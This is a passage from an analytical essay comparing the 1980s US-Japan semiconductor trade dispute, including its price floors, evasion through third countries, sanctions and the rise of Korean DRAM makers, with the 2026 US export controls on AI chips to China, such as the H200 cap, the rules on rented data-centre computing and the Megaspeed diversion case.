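| New Japanese plants in the United States | Lawful avoidance | Good for the general pattern, but without figures |
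| Moving circuit-board assembly out of the United States | Lawful avoidance | Reported threats |
| Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary resisting output cuts | Refusal to cooperate | Secondhand reports |

### Cheap chips in Asia

The most important way around the rules was through other Asian markets. Washington accused Japanese manufacturers of dumping chips in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, directly or through middlemen, as Time's *Trade Face-Off* reported during the dispute. Middlemen were probably harder for MITI to control. A manufacturer such as NEC would need more export licenses the next month, which gave MITI some leverage, but a broker with one load of surplus chips had less to lose. *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute* (Hart 1987) says that MITI tightened its licensing to make it harder to send small batches through third parties.

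These sales probably did not break any rule. The agreement did not explicitly forbid cheap sales outside the United States, and MITI could only ask firms to avoid them. According to the GATT panel's report, it did so at meetings in September 1986, March 1987 and May 1987, where officials also pointed out the likely consequences of refusing. Japanese chipmakers were unenthusiastic about the agreement. Their trade association felt abandoned by MITI in the negotiations, and Irwin suggests that this may explain the association's later reluctance to follow MITI's guidelines.

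### The smuggling stories

Irwin repeats "colorful" stories of traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. The trunk of a car supposedly held about 25,000 chips. If each chip cost $2 less in Asia, a full trunk would save $50,000 before expenses, and Irwin puts the gain at more than $40,000. He names no smuggler and mentions no seizure, so the 25,000 figure describes only what a car could carry.

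Prices make the smuggling stories plausible, at least for a while. By Hart's figures, a 256K DRAM rose from $2.25 in the United States to about $5 by late September 1986, and still cost about $4 at the end of March 1987. Japanese exporters were charging European buyers about ¥307 in January 1987, then roughly $2, which leaves a gap of about $2. But Irwin puts the US price at only $2.20 at the end of 1986, which would have left a smuggler almost no profit. The two probably used different price series. Smuggling would have paid well in the fall of 1986 by either account, but after that only by Hart's.

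Smuggling probably mattered less than the open resale of chips in Asia. The suspension agreements did not bind independent distributors, so a trader could perhaps have declared chips from Hong Kong at the border and sold them legally instead of smuggling them. Cars were also a slow way to supply an industry, since a million chips would have filled 40 trunks.

### Lawful ways around the price floors

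In August 1986, before the two governments had signed the agreement, Motorola arranged to buy dies (bare silicon chips not yet sealed in packages) from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia and ship the finished chips to the United States. Irwin says the purpose was to avoid the price floors. Motorola had stopped making DRAMs during the slump, so the deal also let it sell them again without building a plant.

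American customs rules may explain why the two companies chose Malaysia. For tariff purposes, the US Customs Service treated a DRAM as a product of the country where it was sealed, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission. Japan and the European Community went by where the wafer was made. US Customs therefore treated a Toshiba die that Motorola sealed in Malaysia as a Malaysian chip, while the European Community treated it as Japanese. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the scope of a dumping case does not have to follow the tariff rules.

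Japanese firms could also avoid the price floors by making chips in the United States, because those chips were not imported. In March 1986 Fujitsu was the only Japanese company producing memory chips at an American subsidiary, a San Diego operation with more than 700 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Irwin reports that Japanese firms opened new US production lines to avoid the floors but doesn't say how many. Since a plant takes a year or more to build, new plants could not have helped them much in the first months.

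American buyers could avoid the price floors by having circuit boards assembled abroad, because the floors covered memory chips but not the boards that contained them. Hart reports that board makers threatened to move assembly overseas. One megabyte of memory took 32 chips of 256K, so if each chip cost $5 in the United States and $2.25 abroad, a foreign assembler saved $88 per megabyte. The floors thus encouraged companies to make chips in the United States and assemble products elsewhere.

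Texas Instruments had supported Micron's dumping complaint and sent representatives to testify for it. Yet its Japanese subsidiary was reportedly one of the least cooperative firms, both in cutting output and in keeping to its minimum price for US sales. Ignoring the output guidance was legal, but selling below the minimum price would have broken a suspension agreement if the subsidiary had signed one. Irwin qualifies the claim about the subsidiary with "reportedly", so it is unclear how much of this happened.

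### How Washington proved dumping in Hong Kong

According to Irwin, Japanese firms had stopped dumping chips in the United States by early 1987. The firms filed reports on their US sales, but Washington had no similar reports on sales in Hong Kong, and Japanese officials denied that any dumping was taking place.

In March 1987, according to Irwin, the CIA lured sales agents of Oki Electric, a Japanese DRAM maker, into selling chips in Hong Kong for less than their US price floors. American trade officials then showed the invoices to the Japanese negotiators. Irwin gives this account in a footnote and cites no source. He was a government economist at the time, so he may have heard about the operation from colleagues. Time reported more vaguely that Washington had investigated and "satisfied itself" that dumping had occurred.

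If Irwin's account is right, the invoices refuted a flat denial, but they could not show how common such sales were, especially since the agents were responding to a buyer who wanted a low price. Comparing the prices with the US floors was also open to challenge, because those floors did not apply in Hong Kong.

In October 1986 the SIA proposed retaliation, and in November the US government warned that continued dumping in third countries would end the agreement. On March 19, 1987, the Senate voted 93–0 for a nonbinding resolution that called on the administration to force compliance. A week later the White House's Economic Policy Council endorsed sanctions. Time described its members as reluctant and sharply divided over whether the agreement had been worthwhile. According to Irwin, even opponents of the agreement went along with sanctions because they feared that Congress would react badly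 to another failed trade deal with Japan.

### The tariffs of April 1987

President Reagan announced the sanctions on March 27 and imposed them on April 17. Reagan (1987) proclaimed that Japan had not met its commitments to increase market access or to prevent dumping "through monitoring of costs and export prices". The proclamation took for granted that Japan was obliged to do this monitoring, but MITI said it had no such duty.

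The 100 percent tariffs covered Japanese goods with annual imports of $300 million. Officials argued at length over that figure, and Commerce at one point suggested $1 billion. The Treasury did not expect to collect $300 million in duties, because an importer would owe another $1,000 on a $1,000 computer, and few would pay that when they could buy a similar machine from someone else.

The administration divided the total between its two complaints and lifted the tariffs in stages:

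| Complaint | Imports covered | When lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping in third countries | $135 million | $51 million in June 1987, $84 million in November 1987 |
| Access to the Japanese market | $165 million | With the new agreement in 1991 |

The sanctions list included laptop and desktop computers, televisions and power tools, but no chips. American computer makers did not want to pay more for Japanese parts, and Hart writes that the SIA accepted sanctions on other goods to placate them. The president said in a statement that domestic or other foreign producers could supply everything on the list (Reagan Library 1987), though Irwin writes that laptops were an exception.

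### Why the sanctions helped MITI

Until April 1987, a company could gain by ignoring MITI's guidance while its competitors obeyed. The tariffs made this riskier because they hit the chipmakers' other businesses. NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita were among the targets, and a company that made both chips and computers could now lose computer sales because of chips sold cheaply in Hong Kong.

The tariffs also punished companies collectively, because they fell on listed products rather than on the firm that Washington had caught. If one company dumped, its competitors' products could face tariffs too, so each had a reason to want MITI to control the others. Irwin writes that the sanctions played "directly into MITI's hands", and mentions reports that some MITI officials were secretly pleased. Those reports are hearsay, but the firms' incentives changed whether or not they are true.

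The tariffs' effect is harder to judge. MITI had already tightened its licensing and called for output cuts before Reagan announced them. Demand for computers then recovered during the year, which gave chipmakers less reason to sell below cost. The timing suggests that the tariffs reinforced controls that were already starting to work.

The first reduction, in June, came shortly before the annual summit of the Group of Seven industrial countries, and Irwin attributes it partly to diplomacy. In November, Reagan said that third-country dumping had ended for both DRAMs and EPROMs and removed the rest of the dumping sanctions. His statement, also in the Reagan Library (1987), adds that Japan had assured him it did not limit the quantity of chips produced or supplied. Washington accepted this assurance even though MITI was still guiding output through its forecasts.

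### Megaspeed

Smugglers can make far more profit per chip on AI chips than they could on DRAMs. In the earlier example with invented prices, the cap adds $8,000 to the price of an H200 in China. At that markup, a smuggler would gain as much from five H200s as from Irwin's carload of 25,000 memory chips.

The most prominent investigation of 2026 concerns Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported for the Associated Press that the company is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of US export controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, $12 billion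 would buy 300,000 chips, so if a tenth of them had reached China, that would be 30,000.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the government's account of the investigation:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an inquiry after it identified possible diversion.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents made an on-site check in Singapore with local law-enforcement officials.
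- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

At least five months therefore passed between the start of the inquiry and Nvidia's decision to stop selling. In November 2026, senior House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. In its public statement, the Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, according to Tang.

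These accounts describe suspected, not proven, diversion. The inquiry began before the 50 percent cap existed, so the case does not test the formula. The case is still relevant because the cap depends on Washington's ability to track chips after they leave the United States. A count of licensed exports will understate how many chips reach China if others arrive through Singapore.

Even if BIS set a generous cap on H200 exports, Chinese companies would still have an incentive to smuggle Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they have no easy legal way to buy.

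### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. Since November 2023, US rules have required a license for advanced AI chips if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer is located.

The Trump administration made the license requirement for some chips less clear in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved that requirement from one part of the regulations to another. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that compliance staff at distributors and assemblers began to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Meanwhile, Chinese technology companies had set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere in the region, and these subsidiaries bought or received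 advanced chips.

On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions on the most advanced chips. On Sunday, May 31, BIS issued guidance that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" for such buyers. The word "continue" reflected BIS's position that the requirement had applied without interruption since 2023.

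Some administration officials privately disagreed about whether the government had accidentally left a gap in the rules and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore, according to Bloomberg reporting that Tech Times cites. Unlicensed sales of this kind were illegal if BIS is right, but lawful avoidance if the other officials are. The US and Japanese governments similarly disagreed in 1986 about what the rule required for Japan's third-country sales. This time the disagreement was within one government, which makes it harder to punish a company for choosing the interpretation that suits it.

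### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

A company can use AI chips without owning them or bringing them into its country. If an independent data center in Malaysia rents computing power to a firm in Beijing, the chips stay in Malaysia and the firm sends its data and instructions over the internet. The 50 percent formula covers exports to China and Macau, so these chips don't count toward China's total. A Chinese company could have used its entire share of the H200 ceiling and still rented as much computing power as foreign data centers would provide.

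BIS moved against this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 TPP. Since an H200 scores a little over 15,800,

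12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s.

The limit applies to the computing power rented to these customers, not the size of the data center. A data center with 10,000 H200s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without crossing the limit, but renting out 800 would exceed it, at about 12.6 million TPP. CNAS estimates the ceiling on direct exports to China at 850,000 H200s, more than 1,100 times the number that one data center can rent out without a license.

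Customers could try to avoid the limit by renting 700 chips at each of ten data centers, much as Japanese exporters split contracts to avoid MITI's license checks. The November rule addresses this by adding up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Judging by Morrison Foerster's description, ten unlinked sites could still provide 7,000 chips without any one of them exceeding the limit.

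However, splitting reduces the chips' usefulness more today than it did in 1987. A DRAM was equally useful in a lot of 100 or 10,000. Training a large AI model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so ten isolated groups of 700 are much less useful than one group of 7,000, and connecting them would bring them under the rule. Separation matters less for running finished models, because each group can answer different users' requests. The threshold should therefore restrict large training projects more than everyday use.

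Other features of today's controls block workarounds like those used in the 1980s. Motorola could have a Japanese die treated as Malaysian, at least for tariff purposes, by sealing it in Malaysia. Under the November rule, a US chip remains subject to control even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made product. A price floor applied to a chip only at the time of sale, while the November rule also applies when a data center later changes its customers, whether or not its operator took part in the original sale.

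BIS also added license requirements for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Like the 1987 tariffs, these requirements burden companies that have done nothing wrong along with any that have diverted chips. They may give the five governments a reason to police diversion themselves, if they think that would get the requirements lifted.

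Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The threat should work well on growing data center companies, and most operators will want newer chips. It should have little effect on a company that is content with the chips it has, because BIS can't take those back. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may also fight penalties for rentals before November.

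The rules still have gaps. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and video apps, may qualify for an exemption if they meet reporting and due-diligence conditions. Someone has to verify that a customer is running such a system and not training a language model on the same chips. EconoTimes also reports that senators wrote to Commerce on November 12 about the US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies. These subsidiaries can use chips in the United States without anyone exporting them. If BIS counted such a subsidiary as a US customer under the January formula, its purchases would raise the ceiling for China.

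### Observing a price, a shipment or a user

Each of these rules requires officials to observe something different:

| | Price floors and monitoring, 1986 | 50 percent cap, January 2026 | Data center rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must observe | The price and cost of each sale | How many chips go to US customers and to China | Who uses the chips, and who owns the user |
| Main records | Invoices and factory accounts | Sales and shipping records | Data centers' customer and ownership records |
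| How a company could hide a violation | Hidden discounts, sales through brokers | Shipment through a third country | Front companies, secretly connected sites |
| When the check can end | After the sale | After the chips reach the approved buyer, if they stay there | Never, while the chips are in use |
| Who does the checking | Commerce for US sales, MITI elsewhere | BIS | BIS, relying on exporters and data center operators |

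Legal shipments are the easiest to count because an H200 is a physical object that the exporter has to report. Prices are harder to verify because a rebate can lower them after the invoice. The user of a rented chip is the hardest to verify because customers can change in a day and a company in Singapore may be acting for an owner in China. BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership, according to the rule Johnson quotes.

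The US government also had better sources of information about violations in the 1980s. When a Japanese firm sold chips cheaply in Hong Kong, American chipmakers lost orders there and the SIA complained within weeks. The seller, middleman and buyer of an AI chip diverted to China all benefit from the deal, so none of them has a reason to report it to BIS. The people who warned about Chinese subsidiaries in 2026 did so in an anonymous memo.

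It mattered even more that MITI did the policing. MITI had Japanese firms' cost data, controlled their export licenses and dealt with them on many other matters. It had not wanted the job, but it had a strong reason to do it, because Washington could punish Japan as a whole if it failed. American officials needed only enough evidence to hold Tokyo responsible, and Tokyo then had to find the sellers, so the Americans didn't have to trace every chip through Hong Kong.

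BIS has no such partner in China. Beijing has promised nothing under either 2026 rule, and it called the November controls "economic coercion". It would gain from diversion that gave Chinese companies better chips, and it has no duty to report who uses the chips. Chinese officials have discouraged purchases of H200s, but for their own reasons, and they could stop at any time. A tariff on Chinese goods could punish Beijing for diversion, but it would not enforce a government's promise, as the 1987 tariffs on Japan did.

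That leaves BIS to work through companies and third countries. It can inspect a site with the host country's help, as it did in Singapore, or refuse an operator new chips. On November 20, President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centers in other countries, but he gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials. The Justice Department can prosecute, but a criminal case requires proof against a particular person or company. In 1987, by contrast, Washington imposed tariffs on $300 million of goods less than eight months after signing the agreement, without needing to show which firm had sold which chips.

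## Whether the limits brought in new competitors

MITI could discipline Japanese chipmakers, but it had no authority over South Korean ones, and the US price floors did not cover them either. When DRAM prices rose, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai could sell as many chips as they could make. Irwin writes that the higher prices accelerated the three companies' entry, and Bown writes that they "arguably" did. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* called South Korea "a key beneficiary" of the agreement.

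None of this means that the agreement caused Korean firms to enter. Two of the three had committed themselves to memory chips years earlier.

### Korean plans before 1986

Samsung's founder, Lee Byung Chul, decided in February 1983 to invest heavily in memory chips. The company was having trouble getting chips from Japan for its own electronics. It chose DRAMs because the market was large, the designs were fairly simple, and Japanese firms had already shown that a latecomer could catch up. Samsung licensed DRAM technology from Micron and had a working 64K chip by November 1983. Samsung says it began mass-producing 256K DRAMs in July 1985, a year before the US and Japan reached their agreement.

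Hyundai founded its electronics company in 1983 but began with static memories, which proved too hard for it to make well. It switched to DRAMs in 1985. Goldstar concentrated on other chips and made few DRAMs until the end of the decade.

The slump hurt the Korean firms badly. Samsung's capital spending on chips in 1984 and 1985 was three times its chip sales, and its chip business had lost about $250 million by the end of 1986. Hyundai's chip sales that year were a tenth of its investment. Both firms survived because each belonged to a chaebol, a large family-controlled business group whose profitable companies could support the others. Hyundai's chairman had reportedly allowed for up to five years of losses.

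| | Commitment to DRAMs | What happened when prices rose |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1983 | Recovered five years of investment in about a year |
| Hyundai | 1985 | Made its first profit in 1988 |
| Goldstar | 1989 | Entered after seeing Samsung's success |

Because chip plants take so long to build, much of what Samsung and Hyundai sold in 1987 must have come from plants they had started before the agreement. The shortage made those plants profitable and helped pay for the next ones.

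### What the high prices changed

High prices matter most to a newcomer because its costs start out high. If an established firm makes a chip for $2 with a yield of 80 percent, a newcomer that spends the same amount on each wafer but has a yield of 50 percent spends $3.20 on each working chip. The newcomer would have lost a dollar per chip at the late 1986 price of about $2.20 for a 256K DRAM, and made 30 cents at the late 1988 price of $3.50. Hyundai's first 256K DRAMs, based on a design it had licensed from a small American company, had a yield below 30 percent.

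Samsung's share of the world memory market rose from almost nothing in 1984 to 1.4 percent in 1986, 5.6 percent in 1988 and 10.2 percent in 1993, according to *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry* (Kim, 1996). It grew by about two percentage points a year during the shortage and by less than one a year afterward. This fits the claim that high prices sped up Samsung's rise, although new plants opening on their original schedule could have produced a similar pattern.

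US import figures are less helpful. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang 2024) reports that South Korea supplied 6 percent of American chip imports in 1987 and 16 percent in 1999. In Bown's earlier article, the share jumps from about 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, but the United States changed its product classifications between those years. The figures also cover all chips, not only DRAMs.

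Samsung would probably still have become a major chip producer without the agreement. It kept investing through 1985 and 1986, when it had no reason to expect a rescue. Several American firms had already left the market, and the recovery in computer sales would have raised demand anyway. But Samsung's finances had become precarious before the boom, and without the agreement it would have had less money for later generations of chips.

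The agreement's effect on Hyundai is harder to judge. Hyundai had weaker technology and was still losing money in 1987, the last of the five years of losses its chairman had allowed for. Goldstar's decision depended most on the high prices, because it followed Samsung's profits during the shortage. The agreement probably brought South Korea's rise forward by some years and may have added a third large producer, but it did not create the industry.

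Kim also treats the agreement as one of several causes, along with the chaebol and the Korean state. Bown and Wang note that Samsung and Hyundai received subsidized credit. From 1986, the government also paid about half the cost of a joint project to develop 4M DRAMs, roughly $50 million.

American companies helped too. Texas Instruments, one of the agreement's main American beneficiaries, hired Hyundai to make 256K DRAMs for it from 1986 to 1991. Hyundai earned income from the work and learned how to manufacture the chip.

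Bown and Wang also link the higher prices to the rise of Taiwan, where the government put $100 million into the new foundry TSMC in 1987. That link is weaker, because a foundry did not depend on DRAM prices.

### Why American firms stayed out

The high prices did not bring back the American firms that had stopped making DRAMs. Texas Instruments and Micron, which had kept making them, earned more. Motorola resumed DRAM sales only by selling Toshiba's chips.

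The most serious attempt was U.S. Memories, a consortium that planned to make DRAMs in the United States. In June 1989, AMD, Intel, National Semiconductor, LSI Logic, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment each contributed $50,000 to get it started. Each member also promised to buy a percentage of the output equal to half its ownership stake, so a company that owned 5 percent would buy 2.5 percent of the chips. Even if every share were sold, the owners would have committed to buying only half the output.

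U.S. Memories collapsed in January 1990. It had IBM's support but could not raise enough money, and other large buyers, such as Apple and Sun Microsystems, would not commit to future purchases. They had good reason to stay out, since joining would have tied them to an untested supplier for years, and they would benefit without joining if the new plant brought prices down. Korean chaebol did not have this problem because they could build a plant without first persuading their customers to pay for it.

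Irwin thinks American firms did well to leave memory chips, and the growth figures he reports fit this view. Annual growth in the memory market slowed from almost 15 percent in 1984–88 to about 7 percent in 1988–92. The market for microprocessors and related chips grew by more than 20 percent a year in the later period, and profits there were higher. By 2000, Intel was the world's largest chip company by revenue, and Samsung was second.

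American merchant chipmakers' share of their home market still fell from about 83 percent in 1986 to 70 percent in 1992. The price floors therefore failed to rebuild American DRAM production, even though the wider industry found better opportunities elsewhere.

### The 1992–93 case against Korea

Micron's dumping complaint of April 1992 against the three Korean firms came less than a decade after it had licensed its technology to one of them, Samsung. The Commerce Department based its preliminary margins on information from Micron, then recalculated them after the Korean firms supplied cost data:

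| | Preliminary margin, October 1992 | Final margin, March 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 87.40 percent | 0.74 percent |
| Goldstar | 52.41 percent | 4.97 percent |
| Hyundai | 5.99 percent | 7.19 percent |

Samsung's final dumping margin was about 7 cents on a $10 chip. Korean competition was real, but the final figures give little support to the idea that Samsung owed its success to dumping.

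The injury ruling was also close. In the US International Trade Commission's *DRAMs of One Megabit and Above From the Republic of Korea* (1993), three commissioners found that the imports had injured American producers and three dissented. One of the dissenters, Anne Brunsdale, had also dissented in the 1986 case against Japan. Under US law a tie counts as a finding of injury, so the duties took effect. According to Bown, the duties ended in 2000, after South Korea challenged them at the World Trade Organization.

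Of the eleven US DRAM producers the report lists, seven were American operations of Japanese companies, including NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Fujitsu. The domestic industry that the law now protected from Korea therefore included plants owned by firms earlier accused of dumping.

Commerce also covered some of the workarounds that companies had used in the 1980s. The case included chips made from Korean wafers but packaged in another country, which would have prevented an arrangement like Motorola's with Toshiba in Malaysia. It also included memory modules on a computer's main circuit board, unless the importer certified that nobody connected with it would remove them after import. But these provisions applied only to Korean chips. In 1997 Micron filed another complaint, this time over static memories from Taiwan.

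### Huawei's AI chips

China's effort to make its own chips also began before the export limits that supposedly drive it. Bown traces the aim of replacing foreign chips to a 2014 national plan and the Made in China 2025 program of 2015. The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022.

Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, moved production to mainland China because US restrictions had cut off its access to a foundry, not because Nvidia chips were scarce in China. In 2019 TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in Taiwan. The move took two years, and by 2022 Huawei was making a slightly better chip, the 910B. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* cites this history as evidence that export controls accelerated China's progress, but the history concerns limits on foundry access rather than limits on chip sales to China.

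Huawei's move away from foreign manufacturing was also less complete than it looks. CNAS cites research showing that Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips for the 910B.

Huawei's next models were the 910C, due in 2025, and the 910D. ITIF wrote that analysts expected these chips to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. CNAS's estimate of Chinese production, made in January 2026, implies a lower rating for the 910C. It averages two forecasts for 2026:

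- SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected 300,000 910Cs.
- Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 910Ds.

CNAS converts the two forecasts to an average of 390,000 H200s, measured by TPP, and assumes that a 910D is about equal to an H100. Since the H100 and H200 have nearly the same TPP, a 910C must count as about three-quarters of an H200. The forecasts then equal about 230,000 and 550,000 H200s. The estimated US export ceiling of 890,000 is almost four times the lower forecast but only 1.6 times the higher one.

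SemiAnalysis based its forecast on how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei could get and assumed that Huawei would use all of it. CNAS therefore treats the forecast as covering all Chinese production. If China got or made more of this memory, output could be much higher. The leading supplier, SK Hynix, grew out of the chip businesses of Hyundai and Goldstar, so one of the main limits on Huawei is the supply of a product now dominated by the companies that entered the market in the 1980s.

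According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Chinese chips dominated China's market by August 2026. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports contributed to this, so US export limits can't explain all of Huawei's sales.

### Would selling more H200s hold Huawei back?

ITIF argues that limits on American chip exports give Chinese companies a reason to replace their US suppliers and a larger market for the replacements. American firms meanwhile lose revenue they need for research. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss in 2025 from restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules. On this view, selling more chips to China would help American companies stay ahead and leave Huawei with fewer customers.

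CNAS replies that exports would give China more computing power without changing its plans. If Chinese factories made the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, importing another 890,000 would more than triple that year's new supply, to 1.28 million. CNAS suggests that Beijing's shifting guidance on imports keeps demand for Huawei's chips growing and leaves China the option of cutting off American ones when it no longer needs them.

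Both could be right at different times, depending on whether Huawei can sell everything it makes. Suppose Chinese companies want 1.5 million H200-equivalents a year and prefer Nvidia's chips, and that they can import 850,000 H200s:

| | Chinese capacity of 390,000 | Chinese capacity of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic sales without imports | 390,000 | 1 million |
| Domestic sales with imports | 390,000 | 650,000 |
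| Total supply to buyers with imports | 1.24 million | 1.5 million |

Imports take no sales from domestic chipmakers at the smaller capacity, because buyers still want more chips than all suppliers combined can provide, but they take 350,000 sales at the larger capacity. The production estimates for 2026 are closer to the smaller capacity, which favors CNAS's argument for now. ITIF's argument would become stronger as Chinese capacity grew.

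Imports could still reduce Huawei's profits in the first case by lowering prices. If each domestic chip sold for $3,000 less, Chinese chipmakers would lose about $1.2 billion a year. A loss like that would have been decisive for Samsung in 1986. It matters less in China, where the government created a $47.5 billion chip investment fund in 2024, after similar funds in 2014 and 2019. ITIF cites the historian Chris Miller, who suggests that in almost every year since 2014, Chinese governments at all levels have probably invested as much as the US CHIPS Act provides in total. With that support, Chinese firms can survive losses without the high prices that helped Samsung.

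A shortage of Nvidia chips may have a more lasting effect on software. Programmers who can't get H200s have to adapt their programs to Huawei's chips, after which they have less reason to switch back. In the 1980s a computer maker could replace a Japanese DRAM with a Korean one without rewriting any software, so it was easier for new suppliers to gain customers and to lose them.

### Access to chipmaking tools

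Korean firms could respond to high prices by buying the best equipment available. As late as 1994, when they were overtaking Japanese chipmakers, they imported 91 percent of their chipmaking equipment, more than half of it from Japan.

Chinese firms cannot do the same. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking tools, especially extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. According to ITIF, in 2025 China's main foundry, SMIC, was using a 7-nanometer process and was reportedly close to 5 nanometers, while TSMC had reached 2. (Smaller numbers mean newer processes with more densely packed circuits.) High prices for AI chips can pay for more Chinese factories, but no foreign company is allowed to sell those factories EUV machines.

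ITIF opposes broad limits on chip sales but supports these equipment controls, arguing that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". The controls weaken the comparison with Korea, because scarcity is much less likely to produce a strong competitor quickly if that competitor lacks the tools to expand. But this obstacle may not last. CNAS has noted a Reuters report that China has apparently built a prototype EUV machine. A prototype is far from a tool that can run reliably in a factory, but high prices and state funding give Chinese firms reason to keep trying.

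### Competition under a ratio cap

Unlike a ban on chip sales, the 50 percent formula lets China buy some American chips. If Beijing allowed the purchases, Huawei would at first face substantial competition from an estimated 850,000 H200s.

That competition would fade, because the H200's ceiling does not renew each year. If Chinese production doubled each year from 390,000, cumulative output would pass 850,000 during the second year. Huawei's newer models would also compete with an aging American chip. Allowing Blackwell sales would keep pressure on Huawei longer, but it would also give China much more computing power.

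## Whether the numerical targets were met

While Korean firms were expanding in memory chips, American chipmakers were selling more in Japan. The secret side letter to the 1986 agreement set a target for foreign firms of 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, and they first passed that share in late 1992. Whether Japan kept a promise depends on what the letter committed it to and which chips count as part of the market.

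### What the side letter committed Japan to

The letter recorded an American expectation that Japan thought achievable, not a Japanese promise. It also made the result depend on competition, the foreign firms' sales efforts and Japanese buyers. Under the letter, sales by foreign-owned companies counted wherever the chips were made, so the output of Texas Instruments' plants in Japan helped meet the figure.

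Washington treated the 20 percent figure as a commitment. Tokyo said it had only acknowledged an American hope, and that private companies decided which chips to buy. The wording supports Tokyo's reading, but the circumstances suggest that the figure was a commitment. The US trade representative had asked for 20 percent two months before the settlement, and the United States suspended its market-access case only for as long as Japan fulfilled its commitments. It would have gained little by suspending the case in return for a forecast.

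There was also a precedent for quiet assurances in 1983, when MITI's promise to encourage purchases of American chips came with a confidential note from its negotiator. Irwin quotes Clyde Prestowitz, a former Commerce official, who read "encourage" in that note as a euphemism for administrative guidance. The 1991 agreement moved the 20 percent figure into the published text, set a new target date of the end of 1992, and stated that the figure was not a guarantee.

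### The foreign share from 1986 to 1993

| Date | Foreign share of Japan's chip market |
|---|---|
| Mid-1986 | 8.5 percent |
| Late 1989 | 13.6 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 1992 | 20.2 percent |
| Mid-1993 | About 18 percent |

The American share had stayed near 10 percent for a decade before the agreement, so the rise was a real change. But foreign firms did not reach 20 percent until more than a year after the original five years ended, and they then fell back below it. At the later deadline, they exceeded the target by only 0.2 percentage points, or $10 million if the market was worth $5 billion a quarter. A few large orders placed in December instead of January could have accounted for that margin.

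The side letter did not specify whether one quarter above 20 percent was enough. An American negotiator could call 1992 a success and 1993 a breach, while a Japanese negotiator could say that Japan had met the expectation and had no further obligation.

### Why the share rose

MITI could influence a large part of the market by talking to a few companies. Irwin cites an estimate that Japan's ten largest chipmakers also bought half of all the chips the country used. If only those ten had changed their buying, they would have had to switch about 23 percent of their purchases to foreign suppliers to raise the foreign share of the Japanese market from 8.5 to 20 percent, which is a large shift for companies that made chips themselves.

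The record before 1986 suggests that encouragement alone achieved little. MITI gave its confidential assurance in 1983, and the two governments abolished most chip tariffs in 1985, yet the foreign share was only 8.5 percent in mid-1986. It rose by five points over the next three and a half years, when Japan faced both a numerical target and US tariffs tied partly to market access. The share then passed 20 percent in the last quarter before the new deadline and slipped afterward, which also suggests deliberate buying. However, Washington lifted the remaining tariffs in 1991, so by late 1992 Japan was responding at most to the threat of new ones.

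Some critics credit American companies, which they say had neglected Japan and finally started to work at selling there. Latham (1996) makes this case most fully for cars in *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare?*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. European carmakers offered more than 100 right-hand-drive models, which Japanese drivers need, while American carmakers offered four. By 1993 the Europeans had nearly 35 percent of Japan's luxury car market.

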